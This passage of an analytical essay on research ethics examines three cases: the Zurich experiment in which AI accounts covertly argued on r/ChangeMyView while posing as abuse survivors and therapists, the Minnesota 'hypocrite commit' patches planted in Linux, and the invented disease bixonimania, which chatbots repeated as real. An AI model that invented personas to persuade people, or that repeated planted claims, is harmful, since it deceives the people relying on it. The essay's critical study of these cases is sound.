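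The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo she was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation. The main developments since then have been the Reddit-authorized release of the archive and the research based on it. Neither Reddit's legal demands nor the university's internal investigation seems to have led to a publicly reported outcome.

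### Could a board have waived consent?

The US Common Rule probably did not apply to this experiment, but its five conditions for waiving consent are a useful test of the researchers' defense.

An ethics board could have accepted most of the comments as minimal risk, but not those that invented trauma. The researchers said that their accounts posted 10 to 15 comments a day in a forum that averages about 7,000. That is too few to flood the forum, but the risk to the person who received a comment depended largely on its content. One comment in the archive defends the quality of Costco's roast chicken, and it is hard to see how that could have hurt anyone. A fake account of sexual abuse could more easily have hurt someone who had been abused and had answered it honestly. Casey Fiesler, who studies research ethics and online communities, wrote that deceiving people in this way "is not 'low risk'"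 and that the reactions of forum members showed it had done harm.

The researchers have a stronger case that the study was impracticable without a waiver of consent. They told forum users that experiments with consent cannot show how people behave when they are unaware of attempts to persuade them, "just as they would be in the presence of bad actors." Full disclosure beforehand would make it impossible to study how forum members respond to an AI they believe is human.

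Other researchers have obtained consent and still come closer to that situation than this defense suggests. Participants in the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) agreed at the start to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, though the persuasion itself could still be covert. In the three online experiments behind *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), every participant gave informed consent before talking to a language model. Christian Tarsney, a philosopher who has written about AI and deception, told The Atlantic that the Zurich finding fits laboratory experiments that had already shown AI can be more persuasive than most people.

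None of these studies observed people in a community they had joined for their own reasons, so none is an exact substitute for the Reddit experiment. Whether the condition is met depends on how narrowly a board lets researchers define their question. A team can get consent if it asks how persuasive AI is, but not if it asks how persuasive AI is to people who have not consented. A board that accepted the narrower question without asking why the lack of consent mattered would never find consent practicable.

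**Identifiable private information.** The researchers can argue that this condition did not apply, because anyone could read the posts they used and most of the posters used pseudonyms. The counterargument is that they generated new information. A person may have posted 100 comments without ever stating their ethnicity or politics, and a guess about these could be private even though the comments were public. If the condition did apply, the researchers would have had to show that they needed the profiles. They could have said that commercial and political manipulators target people this way, which is a fair reason to test it once, but not to do so without the ethics committee's knowledge.

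The original posters had asked for counterarguments, which is the researchers' best argument, but they had asked in a forum whose rules banned undisclosed AI. Their request did not amount to consent to receive counterarguments from any source by any means. The moderators wrote that people do not come there "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon." The members also had a more specific interest in knowing whether a story was true. Someone who gives up an opinion about sexual violence because of a survivor's testimony has a good reason to return to it on learning that the survivor did not exist.

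The researchers intended to tell people about the experiment afterwards. They said so in the abstract, contacted the moderators within weeks of finishing, supplied lists of accounts, and set up an email address for concerns. Many researchers do less. *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* (Straub, Burton and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that fewer than 30 percent of papers mention any debriefing.

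However, a general announcement does not reach everyone who took part, and the researchers knew which users they had answered. Oda and colleagues said they did not message people because those people would have forgotten. That reason would not have applied to users who had publicly declared that a comment had changed their view.

The experiment comes close to meeting the condition about later information, arguably meets those on practicability and private information, and fails those on risk and rights. The false personas account for much of that failure. The researchers could have kept the test covert and removed its worst feature by telling their models not to invent personal histories and rejecting any draft that did. They would still have had to address the forum's ban on AI.

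### Hurst's test and the moderators' permission

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva and a member of Switzerland's national advisory commission on biomedical ethics, would add gatekeeper permission to conditions like these. In the Horizons interview *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, she described four things she would check before accepting a study without consent. The risk must be no greater than in daily life. There must be no other scientific way to answer the question. The knowledge must be valuable enough to justify waiving consent. And researchers must tell participants as soon as possible what was done and why, and let them withdraw their data.

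She called the moderators' permission "another level." She explained that ethicists originally developed this requirement for research in rural communities, but that it applies equally to schools, where researchers ask the administration before they start. She thought the researchers should have asked the moderators first too, because moderators have taken on a duty to protect a particular space and enforce its rules.

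Hurst's first two boxes resemble the US conditions and lead to similar conclusions. She thought the fake trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from counting as low risk, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. That reason overlooks some online forums, where people do share such events. The better reason is that people who share them rely on the listener to be sincere.

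The researchers could argue that their study was valuable because almost nobody had measured covert AI persuasion in a real community. The moderators replied that the experiment "demonstrates nothing new" and that OpenAI had recently studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum's data. They overstated their case, because a model's performance on old threads does not show how real people would have answered it. But a new study can still have little value. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that the study's scientific quality was "more than dubious" and that "bad science is bad ethics." He had a point, because the researchers dropped many posts and could not separate the effect of argument from the effect of lying.

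In the debriefing, the researchers do not seem to have offered each person a way to withdraw their data, which is the last part of Hurst's fourth box. They could have added this easily.

The researchers had no comparable fix for the lack of the moderators' permission. The moderators wrote that if the researchers had asked, "we would have declined." The researchers answered that the subject was important enough to justify disobeying the rules. The moderators were not hiding anything and, unlike employers in studies of hiring discrimination, were not the subject of the research. If either had been true, this answer might be persuasive. One moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*) that the forum was happy to provide data and had taken part in a number of studies, but did not accept researchers manipulating members without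 asking.

Hurst and the moderators disagree about whether permission could have made the study acceptable. Hurst said she would have required the moderators' authorization and a debriefing, which implies she might have allowed the study with both. The moderators wrote that even a well-designed study conducted in this way would be unethical. If gatekeepers can refuse on behalf of members but cannot consent for them, Hurst's requirement is necessary but may not be enough.

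She also said she might not have foreseen that the AI would pretend to be a therapist or a victim of abuse. This is a reason to involve moderators, separate from their authority. They read the forum every day, so they would have known that members argue from personal experience, and could have guessed that a model trained to win deltas would do the same.

Partial disclosure was also possible. In *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers who wanted to engage with conspiracy theorists on Reddit identified their accounts as research bots in the account profiles, but not in each comment. They admitted that some people may not have noticed. A notice like this is not consent, but it let anyone who became suspicious find out by checking the profile. The Zurich committee's advice to inform participants as much as possible could reasonably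 have meant at least this.

### What forum users think about being studied

The overwhelmingly hostile reaction to the experiment is poor evidence of what most members thought. The moderators' announcement drew around 1,500 comments from a forum of almost four million users, and angry people are more likely to comment. Surveys are better evidence, although the available ones mostly cover a milder practice, the use of people's posts as data.

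In *When research is the context*, Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak surveyed 403 American Reddit users in September 2020, along with similar numbers of Instagram users and dating app users. Each person read 35 short scenarios that differed in who was collecting data, what they collected, why, and what they told users about it, and rated how appropriate and how concerning each one was. On all three platforms, consent affected the ratings more than any other factor.

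Older figures suggest that people's concern is often mild. The review *Attitudes Toward the Ethics of Research Using Social Media* describes a survey of 564 social media users. When asked about university researchers using their information, 37 percent were not at all concerned, 46 percent were slightly concerned, and about 16 percent were quite or very concerned. This is compatible with the findings of Gilbert and colleagues, since people can be relaxed about a practice and still think that researchers should ask them first.

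These surveys do not test whether people object more strongly to being manipulated in an experiment than to having their posts read, though that would be reasonable to expect. Straub and colleagues came closer by surveying 499 American users of Facebook, X or Reddit about field experiments on social media. They concluded that researchers should be more open about running such experiments, but cautioned that research ethics should not simply follow public opinion.

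### What evidence would settle the question

Researchers could resolve several of the factual disputes without another covert experiment. They could describe the Zurich design, including the profiling and the false personas, to a random sample of users of a similar forum and ask whether they would agree to it. They should ask separately about a version without those features. If most people accepted the milder version and rejected the original, that would support waiving consent for covert tests of honest arguments and count heavily against what the Zurich team did.

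Researchers could also test the claim that consent ruins the results. They could recruit volunteers and tell one group that some replies over the next three months will come from an AI, and another only that the study concerns online discussion. If the AI is about as persuasive in both groups, awareness probably matters less than the Zurich researchers assumed. If it is much less persuasive in the group told about the AI, the Zurich researchers' argument becomes stronger. Because all the volunteers would know they were in a study, the results could still differ from those of a fully covert experiment.

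Forum records could help show whether the experiment did harm. Anyone can compare how often r/ChangeMyView members posted, awarded deltas and accused each other of being bots before and after April 26, 2025, then compare those changes with changes in similar forums over the same period. A lasting drop in deltas would suggest that members had become less willing to trust one another, although the general spread of AI-written comments might explain part of the drop.

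This would matter to people who accept waivers of consent in principle, including Hurst, most ethics boards and the researchers themselves, but not to someone who agrees with Baumrind that research on people without their knowledge is always wrong. Even for those who accept waivers, a survey showing that most members would have agreed would not answer Schrag's objection about the minority who would refuse. Nor would it settle whether a majority could overrule moderators who had already said no.

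## Who counts as harmed? Maintainers, bystanders and the Linux experiment

Most of the people burdened by the Linux experiment had never seen the patches it used. In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers sent a handful of small patches to the Linux kernel under false names, and only a few reviewers replied. Eight months later, a leading maintainer told his colleagues to reject patches from anyone at the university, and more than 80 developers helped recheck hundreds of the university's earlier patches.

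### What the researchers sent

A "hypocrite commit" exploits what the researchers Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu called an "immature vulnerability," code in which every condition for a security hole is present except one. An attacker can offer a patch that fixes a minor bug and also supplies the missing condition, so the reviewer sees a few lines of code that do something useful.

Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, said they had used software to find three such places in the kernel. For each, they wrote a faulty patch of fewer than five lines and a correct version. They planned to email the faulty patch and, as soon as a maintainer replied that it looked good, point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply it, and supply the correct patch. They also studied 138 older patches in which other people had introduced bugs, a part of the project that deceived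 nobody.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, later reconstructed what had happened. Its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) identifies five patches from two invented people, "James Bond" and "George Acosta":

| Sent in 2020 | What it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 4 | A genuine attempt at a fix, sent under a false name by mistake, according to the researchers | Maintainers ignored it because they had realized the name was false |
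| August 9 | Faulty, and copied from an earlier bad patch | Maintainers quickly rejected it |
| August 20 | Meant to be faulty, but actually valid | A maintainer accepted it, and it entered the kernel's code |
| August 20 | Faulty | A reviewer noticed the flaw and suggested corrections, which the sender ignored |
| August 21 | Faulty | A maintainer noticed the flaw, and the sender apologized for the bother |

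Published accounts disagree about whether any of these patches got into the kernel. PortSwigger's *University of Minnesota banned from Linux kernel contributions* reported that maintainers had accepted security vulnerabilities into the kernel. Wu and Lu said none of their faulty patches had gone beyond email. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) listed four patches from the study, one of them valid, and said all four had stopped at the review stage.

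The advisory board's version is the most convincing, because it cites the public emails and the kernel's record of the patch that was accepted. On that evidence, no faulty patch from the experiment entered the kernel, but one valid patch did. The board also contradicts Wu and Lu's description, which suggests that maintainers approved the faulty patches and then heard about the flaws from the researchers. According to the board, the reviewers found the flaws or recognized the false name themselves.

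The researchers had meant the valid patch to be faulty, and the paper they later submitted still described it that way. Their safeguard was to step in before a bad patch went any further, but they asked about this one only after the maintainer had accepted it, and it was merged anyway. It did no damage because they had misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked.

### An ethics finding after the fact

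Wu and Lu did not consult the university's ethics board before the experiment, because they did not think they were studying people. In November 2020 a leading security conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, accepted their paper. Lu posted the abstract on Twitter, and other researchers objected. The pair went to the board only after these objections, and it decided that the work was not human research.

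Wu and Lu agreed with the board because, they said, they had studied a process rather than individual behavior and had written to a community rather than to particular people. In *We do not appreciate being experimented on*, Feitelson (2021) replies that a community consists of individuals, and that the researchers obtained information about how some of them behaved. He also notes that Wu and Lu took care to hide the reviewers' identities, since a maintainer who had approved bad code might be embarrassed. That protection seems unnecessary if the study revealed nothing about the reviewers.

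The researchers also said they had received an "exempt" letter, which makes the board's finding unclear. Under the US rules, exempt research does involve human subjects, but in a way that frees it from most requirements. Whatever the board meant, it could not have changed the design, because the emails had gone out months earlier.

### The ban and the re-review

The Minnesota group sent no more patches for seven months. Then, on April 6, 2021, another member sent five, and maintainers found them poor. *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, quotes the Linux news site LWN as saying that a buggy patch from an experimental code-analysis tool triggered what followed, and that kernel developers suspected the deception was continuing. The university says these patches were part of a separate project and that the sender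 meant them as real fixes.

On April 20, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, wrote that the community did not appreciate "being experimented on." He asked colleagues to stop accepting patches from the university and began to re-examine the ones they had already accepted. The advisory board, of which he was a member, published the results on May 5:

| Result of the re-review | Commits |
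|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of repair | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed by someone | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code had gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Incorrect, and removed at the author's request | 1 |
| **Total** | **435** |

The 39 seem to include the valid patch from the experiment, which the maintainers removed because it was submitted under a false name. The board treated the rest as honest mistakes from earlier bug-fixing projects. In a message to the kernel mailing list in May, Kroah-Hartman said the final repairs were seven simple removals and 31 cases where developers replaced a bad patch with a proper one.

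The researchers apologized on April 24. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), they explained that they had not asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout for the hypocrite patches." Two days later Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper from the conference. They wrote that they did not want to benefit from an improper study or for others to copy its method.

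### What researchers owe people outside a study

Medical researchers had already faced the problem of harm to outsiders. A patient in a gene therapy trial may shed the virus that carries the new gene and infect a relative who never consented to the research. The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman drew attention to such people in *Medical Research, Risk, and Bystanders* (2005). David Resnik and Richard Sharp argued in *Protecting Third Parties in Human Subjects Research* (2006) that researchers and ethics boards have duties to them too.

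The philosopher Daniel Hausman asked in *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007) whether ethics boards should deal with risks to bystanders at all. One argument against this is that researchers owe bystanders only the ordinary care that everyone owes to everyone else. People impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive or put up a building, and society manages those risks with laws, inspections and lawsuits. Research subjects get extra protection because researchers use them to obtain data, which researchers don't do with bystanders.

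Bystanders are worse placed than volunteers because they may not know there is anything to refuse. Drivers accept risk from one another partly because they all get to drive, but kernel reviewers get no comparable benefit from a stranger's planted patch. Ordinary care is also more demanding than it sounds. Someone who digs a hole in a sidewalk has to put a barrier around it and fill it in afterwards, even though the people walking past are not research subjects.

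Seema Shah and colleagues connected this question to the value of the research in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018). They had served on a panel that considered whether researchers could deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus. An infected volunteer might pass the virus to a sexual partner, and infection during pregnancy can seriously damage a fetus. The panel concluded in 2017 that such a trial was not yet justified, partly because of this risk. *Social value* is the benefit that society gets from the knowledge a study produces. It is nearly the only justification for putting a bystander at risk, because the bystander has not consented and gets no personal benefit from the study.

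Under the US rules, a review board weighing a study's risks against its benefits counts the value of the knowledge to outsiders, but it considers only the risks to subjects.

The Minnesota experiment addressed a serious danger, since attackers do try to get bad code into shared software, but its social value is open to question. Wu and Lu themselves called bug-introducing patches "a known problem" that several earlier papers had shown, and when they wrote to kernel developers about it, the developers replied that they already knew. Most of what was new, such as the idea of the immature vulnerability and the analysis of why reviewers miss bad patches, didn't depend on deceiving anyone.

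The live test added very little to this. Reviewers stopped all three faulty patches, and the advisory board took this as a sign that its review process had "worked as intended." Three patches are too few to show that, since even reviewers who missed six out of every ten such patches would catch three in a row about 6 percent of the time. The re-review is better evidence, and less flattering, because it turned up more than 60 incorrect patches that reviewers had earlier accepted from people who were not trying to fool them.

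### The reviewers' time

Wu and Lu admitted that they had wasted maintainers' "precious time" and said they had tried to limit this by keeping the patches short. The people who answered the original emails probably lost minutes or hours. The loss was worse because one reviewer, who took the sender for a beginner, had spent the time explaining how to fix the patch. The board wrote that it was "especially hurtful" for an educational institution to have wasted someone's effort to teach.

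The re-review took far more work. In *Char/misc driver fixes for 5.13-rc3*, Kroah-Hartman (2021) later thanked "over 80 different developers" for their help. Nobody seems to have published how many hours it took. If each of the 435 commits took 20 minutes, which is only a guess, the total would be 145 hours, not counting the time spent writing the report and the 31 new fixes. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, but others work on the kernel as part of their job, and their employers would have paid for some of that time.

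Not everyone accepts that the researchers caused this second harm. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader complained that Kroah-Hartman had unilaterally decided "to dump a load of extra review work on maintainers." The patches that prompted Kroah-Hartman's decision were submitted in good faith, so in a sense the re-review resulted from his mistake. Another commenter replied that a project that sees signs of foul play should remove everything suspicious first and investigate afterwards.

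I find the second view more persuasive, mainly because the researchers didn't publicly identify the study's patches when they defended it in December 2020. They did so on April 27, 2021, a week after the ban, once the people in those email threads had agreed. Until then, the maintainers had no reliable way to tell a handful of planted patches from hundreds of genuine ones. The researchers had used throwaway email accounts partly so that nobody could find the reviewers by searching for the messages. This protected a few subjects from embarrassment but made it much harder for everyone else to know what needed checking.

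The researchers could have avoided most of this by giving the list privately to the kernel's security team as soon as the test ended. A maintainer who knew about all five patches might still have been annoyed by the poor patches in April, but would have had less reason to recheck three years of work.

The re-review also removed dozens of real bugs, so any estimate of the harm should subtract something for those repairs. The repairs don't cancel the harm, because the developers might have chosen to spend those hours on something more urgent.

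LWN's readers also disagreed about whether lost time counts as a research harm at all. One, who said he was among the four researchers who had first complained to the conference, argued that any harmful effect of an experiment without consent is unethical, "wasted time included." Another thought that applying the Nuremberg Code, the postwar rules on medical experiments, to "this rather trivial timewasting" trivialized the code. He noted that his employer sends staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. A third replied that somebody senior will have authorized those tests, and that employees have usually accepted terms of use that allow them. The kernel maintainers had not agreed to anything similar.

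The objector is right that this was nothing like a medical atrocity, but lesser harms also need a justification. The experiment took up maintainers' time, which the board called "the resource that is in shortest supply in our community."

### People who use the software

Everyone who runs Linux was a bystander too. *Beyond the Repository*, an article in *ACM Queue*, points out that open-source code may run a person's insulin pump or help decide who is eligible for benefits, and that some of these systems can be updated only during scheduled maintenance, if at all. If a planted bug reached such a system, a correction the next day might not help.

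On the available evidence, the faulty patches harmed no users. They did put users at risk, though, and it is fair to judge the researchers by that risk as well as by the outcome. The risk was probably low, because the patches were short, the researchers meant to withdraw them, and new kernel code normally goes through further testing before most people run it. Still, the patch that got in shows that the plan depended on the researchers understanding their own changes and on maintainers reading a follow-up email in time.

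Removing every patch from the university in response would have brought back hundreds of bugs that those patches had fixed. Developers kept the correct patches, and Kroah-Hartman said that the new fixes left no regressions.

### Uninvolved students and colleagues

The ban applied to a university, so it affected people who had nothing to do with the study. The clearest case is the researcher who sent the April patches and was accused of experimenting on the maintainers. The developers also rechecked other people's work because of their email addresses. Nine of the rechecked commits dated from 2006 to 2013, before the research group existed. The developers also rechecked patches that a former member of the group had written after leaving for another university.

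Some messages accompanying the proposed removals said that commits from the university's addresses had been submitted in "bad faith," which was untrue of nearly all of them. In an exchange with the developer Pavel Machek (2021), Kees Cook of the advisory board agreed that the wording was "sub-optimal" because it didn't clearly separate malicious changes from valid fixes. "Sub-optimal" understates the harm this wording could do to a student who includes kernel patches in a job application.

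Responsibility for this harm is harder to assign than responsibility for the lost time. Kroah-Hartman could have banned only the research group, though he did not yet know who belonged to it, and the senders in 2020 had used false names. Although the researchers could not have predicted the exact response, they could have predicted that maintainers who discovered the deception would become suspicious of the researchers' colleagues, because maintainers have little besides a name and an address to judge contributors by. Medical ethics rarely has to consider bystanders like these colleagues, who are at risk only from other people's reaction to the research.

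The university also had to repair this. According to TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel*, the advisory board wanted details of all the university's contributions before it would accept more. The board later recommended that an experienced developer at the university check patches before submission, and warned that unchecked patches would meet "a chilly reception." It also promised to help write guidance for researchers, which the kernel project later adopted.

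### What developers and researchers think

Feitelson tried to find out which experiments on their projects open-source developers consider acceptable. In late 2021 he invited 2,000 active GitHub contributors and 151 researchers who study software development to take a survey. About 9 percent of the contributors and 30 percent of the researchers replied. After moving some respondents between the groups, he had answers from 168 developers and 56 researchers.

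Most of the developers and most of the researchers thought the ban was justified, and nearly all the others thought it somewhat exaggerated. Only about 13 percent agreed with the university's ethics board that the experiment was not human research. Half of the remaining developers thought the board was wrong and half found it hard to tell, while a clear majority of the researchers thought it was wrong.

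Hardly anyone in either group thought the study was fine, but the groups differed over its worst offense. Researchers most often chose the waste of maintainers' time. Developers, the group whose time had been wasted, most often chose the risk that buggy code would reach users.

Many respondents approved of a researcher who submits valid bug fixes to see how long a project takes to accept them, even though that study also uses reviewers' time. They strongly opposed a researcher who submits a minor bug to see whether anyone notices, and many described doing this with a security bug as "criminal," the harshest of seven possible ratings. This suggests that the reviewers' time is only part of the complaint, since time spent checking a good patch helps the project, unlike time spent checking a fake.

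Feitelson also asked whether an experiment on how well maintainers detect bugs could be ethical. Many researchers, and a fair number of developers, would allow it with informed consent, even if that made the results somewhat less valid. Many developers would also accept an experiment that the project's leaders had approved but the individual reviewers didn't know about, which is more permissive than the usual view of group consent. Several developers wanted researchers to compensate maintainers for lost time or donate to the project.

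These answers come from people who chose to reply, six months after a scandal that most of them had heard about. Feitelson acknowledges that people with strong feelings were probably more likely to take part, and one respondent wrote, "We are NOT computers." The finding that so few approved of the study is therefore weaker than it looks. The same bias makes the tolerance for approved experiments more striking, since a less angry group would presumably have been at least as willing.

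### Reviewing AI-written code

Maintainers' time has become scarcer since the Minnesota study, because a language model can produce a plausible patch in minutes and a person still has to check it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about AI-written pull requests, which are changes that contributors submit for review. Most did not reject such work outright, but they wanted a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code later. When these were missing, reviewers had to do work the contributor should have done.

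Rahman and colleagues also collect figures from other recent studies. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Rounds vary in length, so this figure does not measure the extra time spent. In a study of 294 projects, the acceptance rate for one-time contributors' work was about 18 percent lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. Some communities had introduced measures to protect their reviewers that also make it harder for newcomers to join.

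This makes it harder to justify repeating the Minnesota study with an AI agent. The same planted patch now takes time from maintainers who have less to spare. It would also usually have to come from an apparent newcomer, and each newcomer who turns out to be fake gives them another reason to ignore real ones. The researchers might also break a project's rules. One team examined the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found that 118 had a policy on AI contributions. About half of those policies required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

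Bad patches, like fake GitHub stars, are already common, but that doesn't lessen the harm to a reviewer who spends an evening coaching a beginner who doesn't exist.

### How to measure the damage

People still argue about how much harm the Minnesota experiment did, largely because nobody measured it. Some of the evidence is still recoverable. A researcher could ask the developers whom the advisory board thanked how long the work took and what they put off to do it. Their memories will be poor after five years, but the dates of their emails would give a rough check. The researcher could also count how many of the repaired bugs were serious, which would show how much of that time was useful.

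The effect on trust would show up in how maintainers treated strangers. The kernel's mailing lists are public, so anyone can compare how quickly first-time contributors got a reply, and how often reviewers gave them advice, before and after April 2021. If kernel reviewers became slower or curter with newcomers and reviewers on other large projects didn't, the experiment probably led kernel reviewers to give real beginners less of the help they had given the fake one.

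A useful measure of the ban's harm to the university's students is how many had sent patches before it and never sent another. That number could easily be small, since few students contribute to the kernel, and it would leave out those who were about to start.

Future researchers have an easier task because they can decide what to record before they begin. They could log every reply, estimate the time it took, and stop when the total reaches a set limit. Such a limit would have held the Minnesota experiment to a few hours of reviewers' time, but it wouldn't have covered the re-review, which began long after the researchers thought they had finished.

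## Can planted content be cleaned up? The invented disease and other false records

In early 2024, researchers led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg began publishing material about bixonimania, an eye disease they had invented. Chatbots were describing the disease as real by April, but the fake papers stayed online for almost two years. In that time, a medical journal published an article that cited one of them. The journal later retracted the article.

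### How the disease spread

Osmanovic Thunström lectures to students, mostly in medicine and psychology, on how language models work, and she had noticed that few people understood where the models get their information. She said she had wanted an example that "leaves breadcrumbs throughout the whole system" in a May 2026 podcast interview, Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2007, and she expected chatbots to repeat anything in that collection that looked credible. So she invented a university and a researcher, and mentioned the disease in several kinds of source.

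According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team put two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server. The server, Preprints.org, posted *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) on April 26, eleven days after receiving it. This paper describes software that supposedly diagnoses the disease from eyelid color. The other paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a fake clinical trial in which four weeks of blue light turned people's eyelids pink. It went online on May 6, two days after the researchers submitted it.

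The researchers filled both papers with jokes to signal that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means roughly "lying loser." The listed funder is a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, credited "for its work in advanced trickery." The machine-learning paper thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise, and its results section includes the remark that "this entire paper is made up."

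Smithsonian magazine reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition," and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers followed direct questions about bixonimania, and others followed questions about discolored eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström said that when she described only symptoms, chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. She gave no figures for how often this happened.

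The dates suggest that training data contributed little to the earliest answers. The machine-learning paper was online for only the last five days of April, and developers usually take months to train and release a model. The chatbots probably found the blog posts or the new paper by searching the web. This is fairly good news for cleanup, since a chatbot that relies on a search cannot find a page that is no longer online.

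### The article that cited it

In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, three dermatologists in India, published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. They described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the fake trial. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal had now mentioned it. That is plausible, but she offered no comparison of chatbots' answers from before and after the study was published.

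The journal *Cureus* retracted the article on March 30, 2026. In the *Retraction* notice (2026), the editor-in-chief cited "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease," and a resulting loss of confidence in the work. The authors disagreed with the decision.

The researchers deserve some of the blame for citing a paper whose title ends in "an RCT with an r-BS design," but their patients do not. The patients agreed to examinations, blood tests and questionnaires between January 2023 and July 2024, mostly before the fake papers existed, so the invented disease cannot have affected most of the measurements. Even so, few doctors will now rely on the measurements. The planted paper was not the only cause. The editor also objected to two other references, although the notice singles out the planted one.

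### The researcher's precautions and the server's response

Osmanovic Thunström said her team had talked to physicians, patients and others to make the study "as nondamaging as possible." In consulting patients, the team did more for the people it might affect than most researchers in the earlier cases did. She kept the study small and did not try to promote the disease widely. But she did not mention an agreement with the server or a date for taking the papers down. She guessed that other manuscripts had cited the disease and hoped that reviewers had stopped them, but said "we cannot know if that's happened."

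If the team had stopped as soon as a chatbot repeated the claim, it would never have posted the fake trial paper that the dermatologists cited. Osmanovic Thunström could answer that she wanted to follow the claim through the whole system, from a loose mention to an accepted disease, which takes longer. But the further the claim travels, the harder it is to remove.

The case became widely known in April 2026. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, says the chatbots misled users. No published account seems to identify a user who acted on the advice. The advice could have caused more harm than a symptom as mild as pink eyelids suggests. According to the machine-learning paper, doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, and most patients recover after wearing glasses that filter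 blue light for two weeks. Someone with an infection might have tried the glasses first. However, N1's *How a scientist of Bosnian origin tricked artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that chatbots urged users to see an ophthalmologist, which is reasonable advice for anyone with a sore eye.

Preprints.org withdrew the fake trial on April 10, and the machine-learning paper is gone too. Five days later, the Preprints.org Editorial Office (2026) wrote in *Preprints in the Age of AI* that AI systems appear to give preprints the same authority as peer-reviewed findings, and that AI developers needed to fix this. The editors listed safeguards they had added since 2024, including closer checks on authors and a bigger role for the advisory board. They also warned that fabricated submissions could undermine trust and put "unnecessary strain" on systems that support open science. They did not explain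 how their screening had let through a paper that stated that it was made up.

### Where removal still works

A false record can pass through five places, and removal gets harder along the way.

| Where the claim is | How it gets there | Whether removal still works |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint server | The researchers submit a paper | Yes, if the server's editors agree |
| Search engines and citation indexes | They copy the paper's title, authors and identifier | Partly, because they can mark an entry, but the identifier's record is permanent |
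| Chatbots that search the web | They retrieve the page while composing an answer | Yes for later answers, once every copy they can find is gone or marked |
| Citing papers | Other authors repeat the claim | Only if another publisher corrects or retracts its own article |
| Training data | Developers collect copies of web pages | For future models, if developers exclude the page, but not for models they have already trained |

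Researchers may not be able to remove a planted paper even from the server where they posted it. Rye (2025), in *Withdrawing Your Preprint*, explains that authors cannot withdraw a paper they have posted on Preprints.org. Only editors and advisory board members can, for reasons such as misconduct or serious error. A team that posts there therefore cannot guarantee its ethics board a removal date on its own. Authors can upload a revised version, so Osmanovic Thunström's team could have added a large warning to each paper at any time, but the server would still have kept the earlier version.

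Indexes depend on the information the preprint server supplies. A preprint normally has a DOI, a permanent identifier that other databases use to find it. According to bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), the server adds "Withdrawn:" to the start of a withdrawn paper's title so that the word also appears in search results and academic indexes. Other services pick up the new title through ordinary indexing, so a service that copied the entry and never checks it again will miss the change.

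Journals act more slowly. The dermatologists' article stood for sixteen months before it was retracted, and its text is still online alongside a separate retraction notice. Anyone who copied the fake trial is also allowed to keep distributing it, because the researchers released it under an open license, which appears even on the withdrawal page.

Removing a page does not change a model already trained on it. The developer can filter the model's answers or leave the page out of future training, but neither step affects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It is unclear whether any developer trained a model on the bixonimania papers, or how much two papers would have affected it.

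### False references rarely disappear by themselves

Recent evidence from references invented by language models suggests that reviewers can't be relied on to catch a planted claim before it spreads. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and an archive of journal articles. Some references never match a real title because of typing errors or gaps in databases, so the study counted only the excess over the rate from before language models became common. It estimated that about 147,000 invented references would enter these four collections in 2025.

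They then traced 2,241 preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published. About 85 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions. Moderators at arXiv, the largest server in the study, rejected papers with invented references more often than other papers, but an estimated 79 percent of such references got past them.

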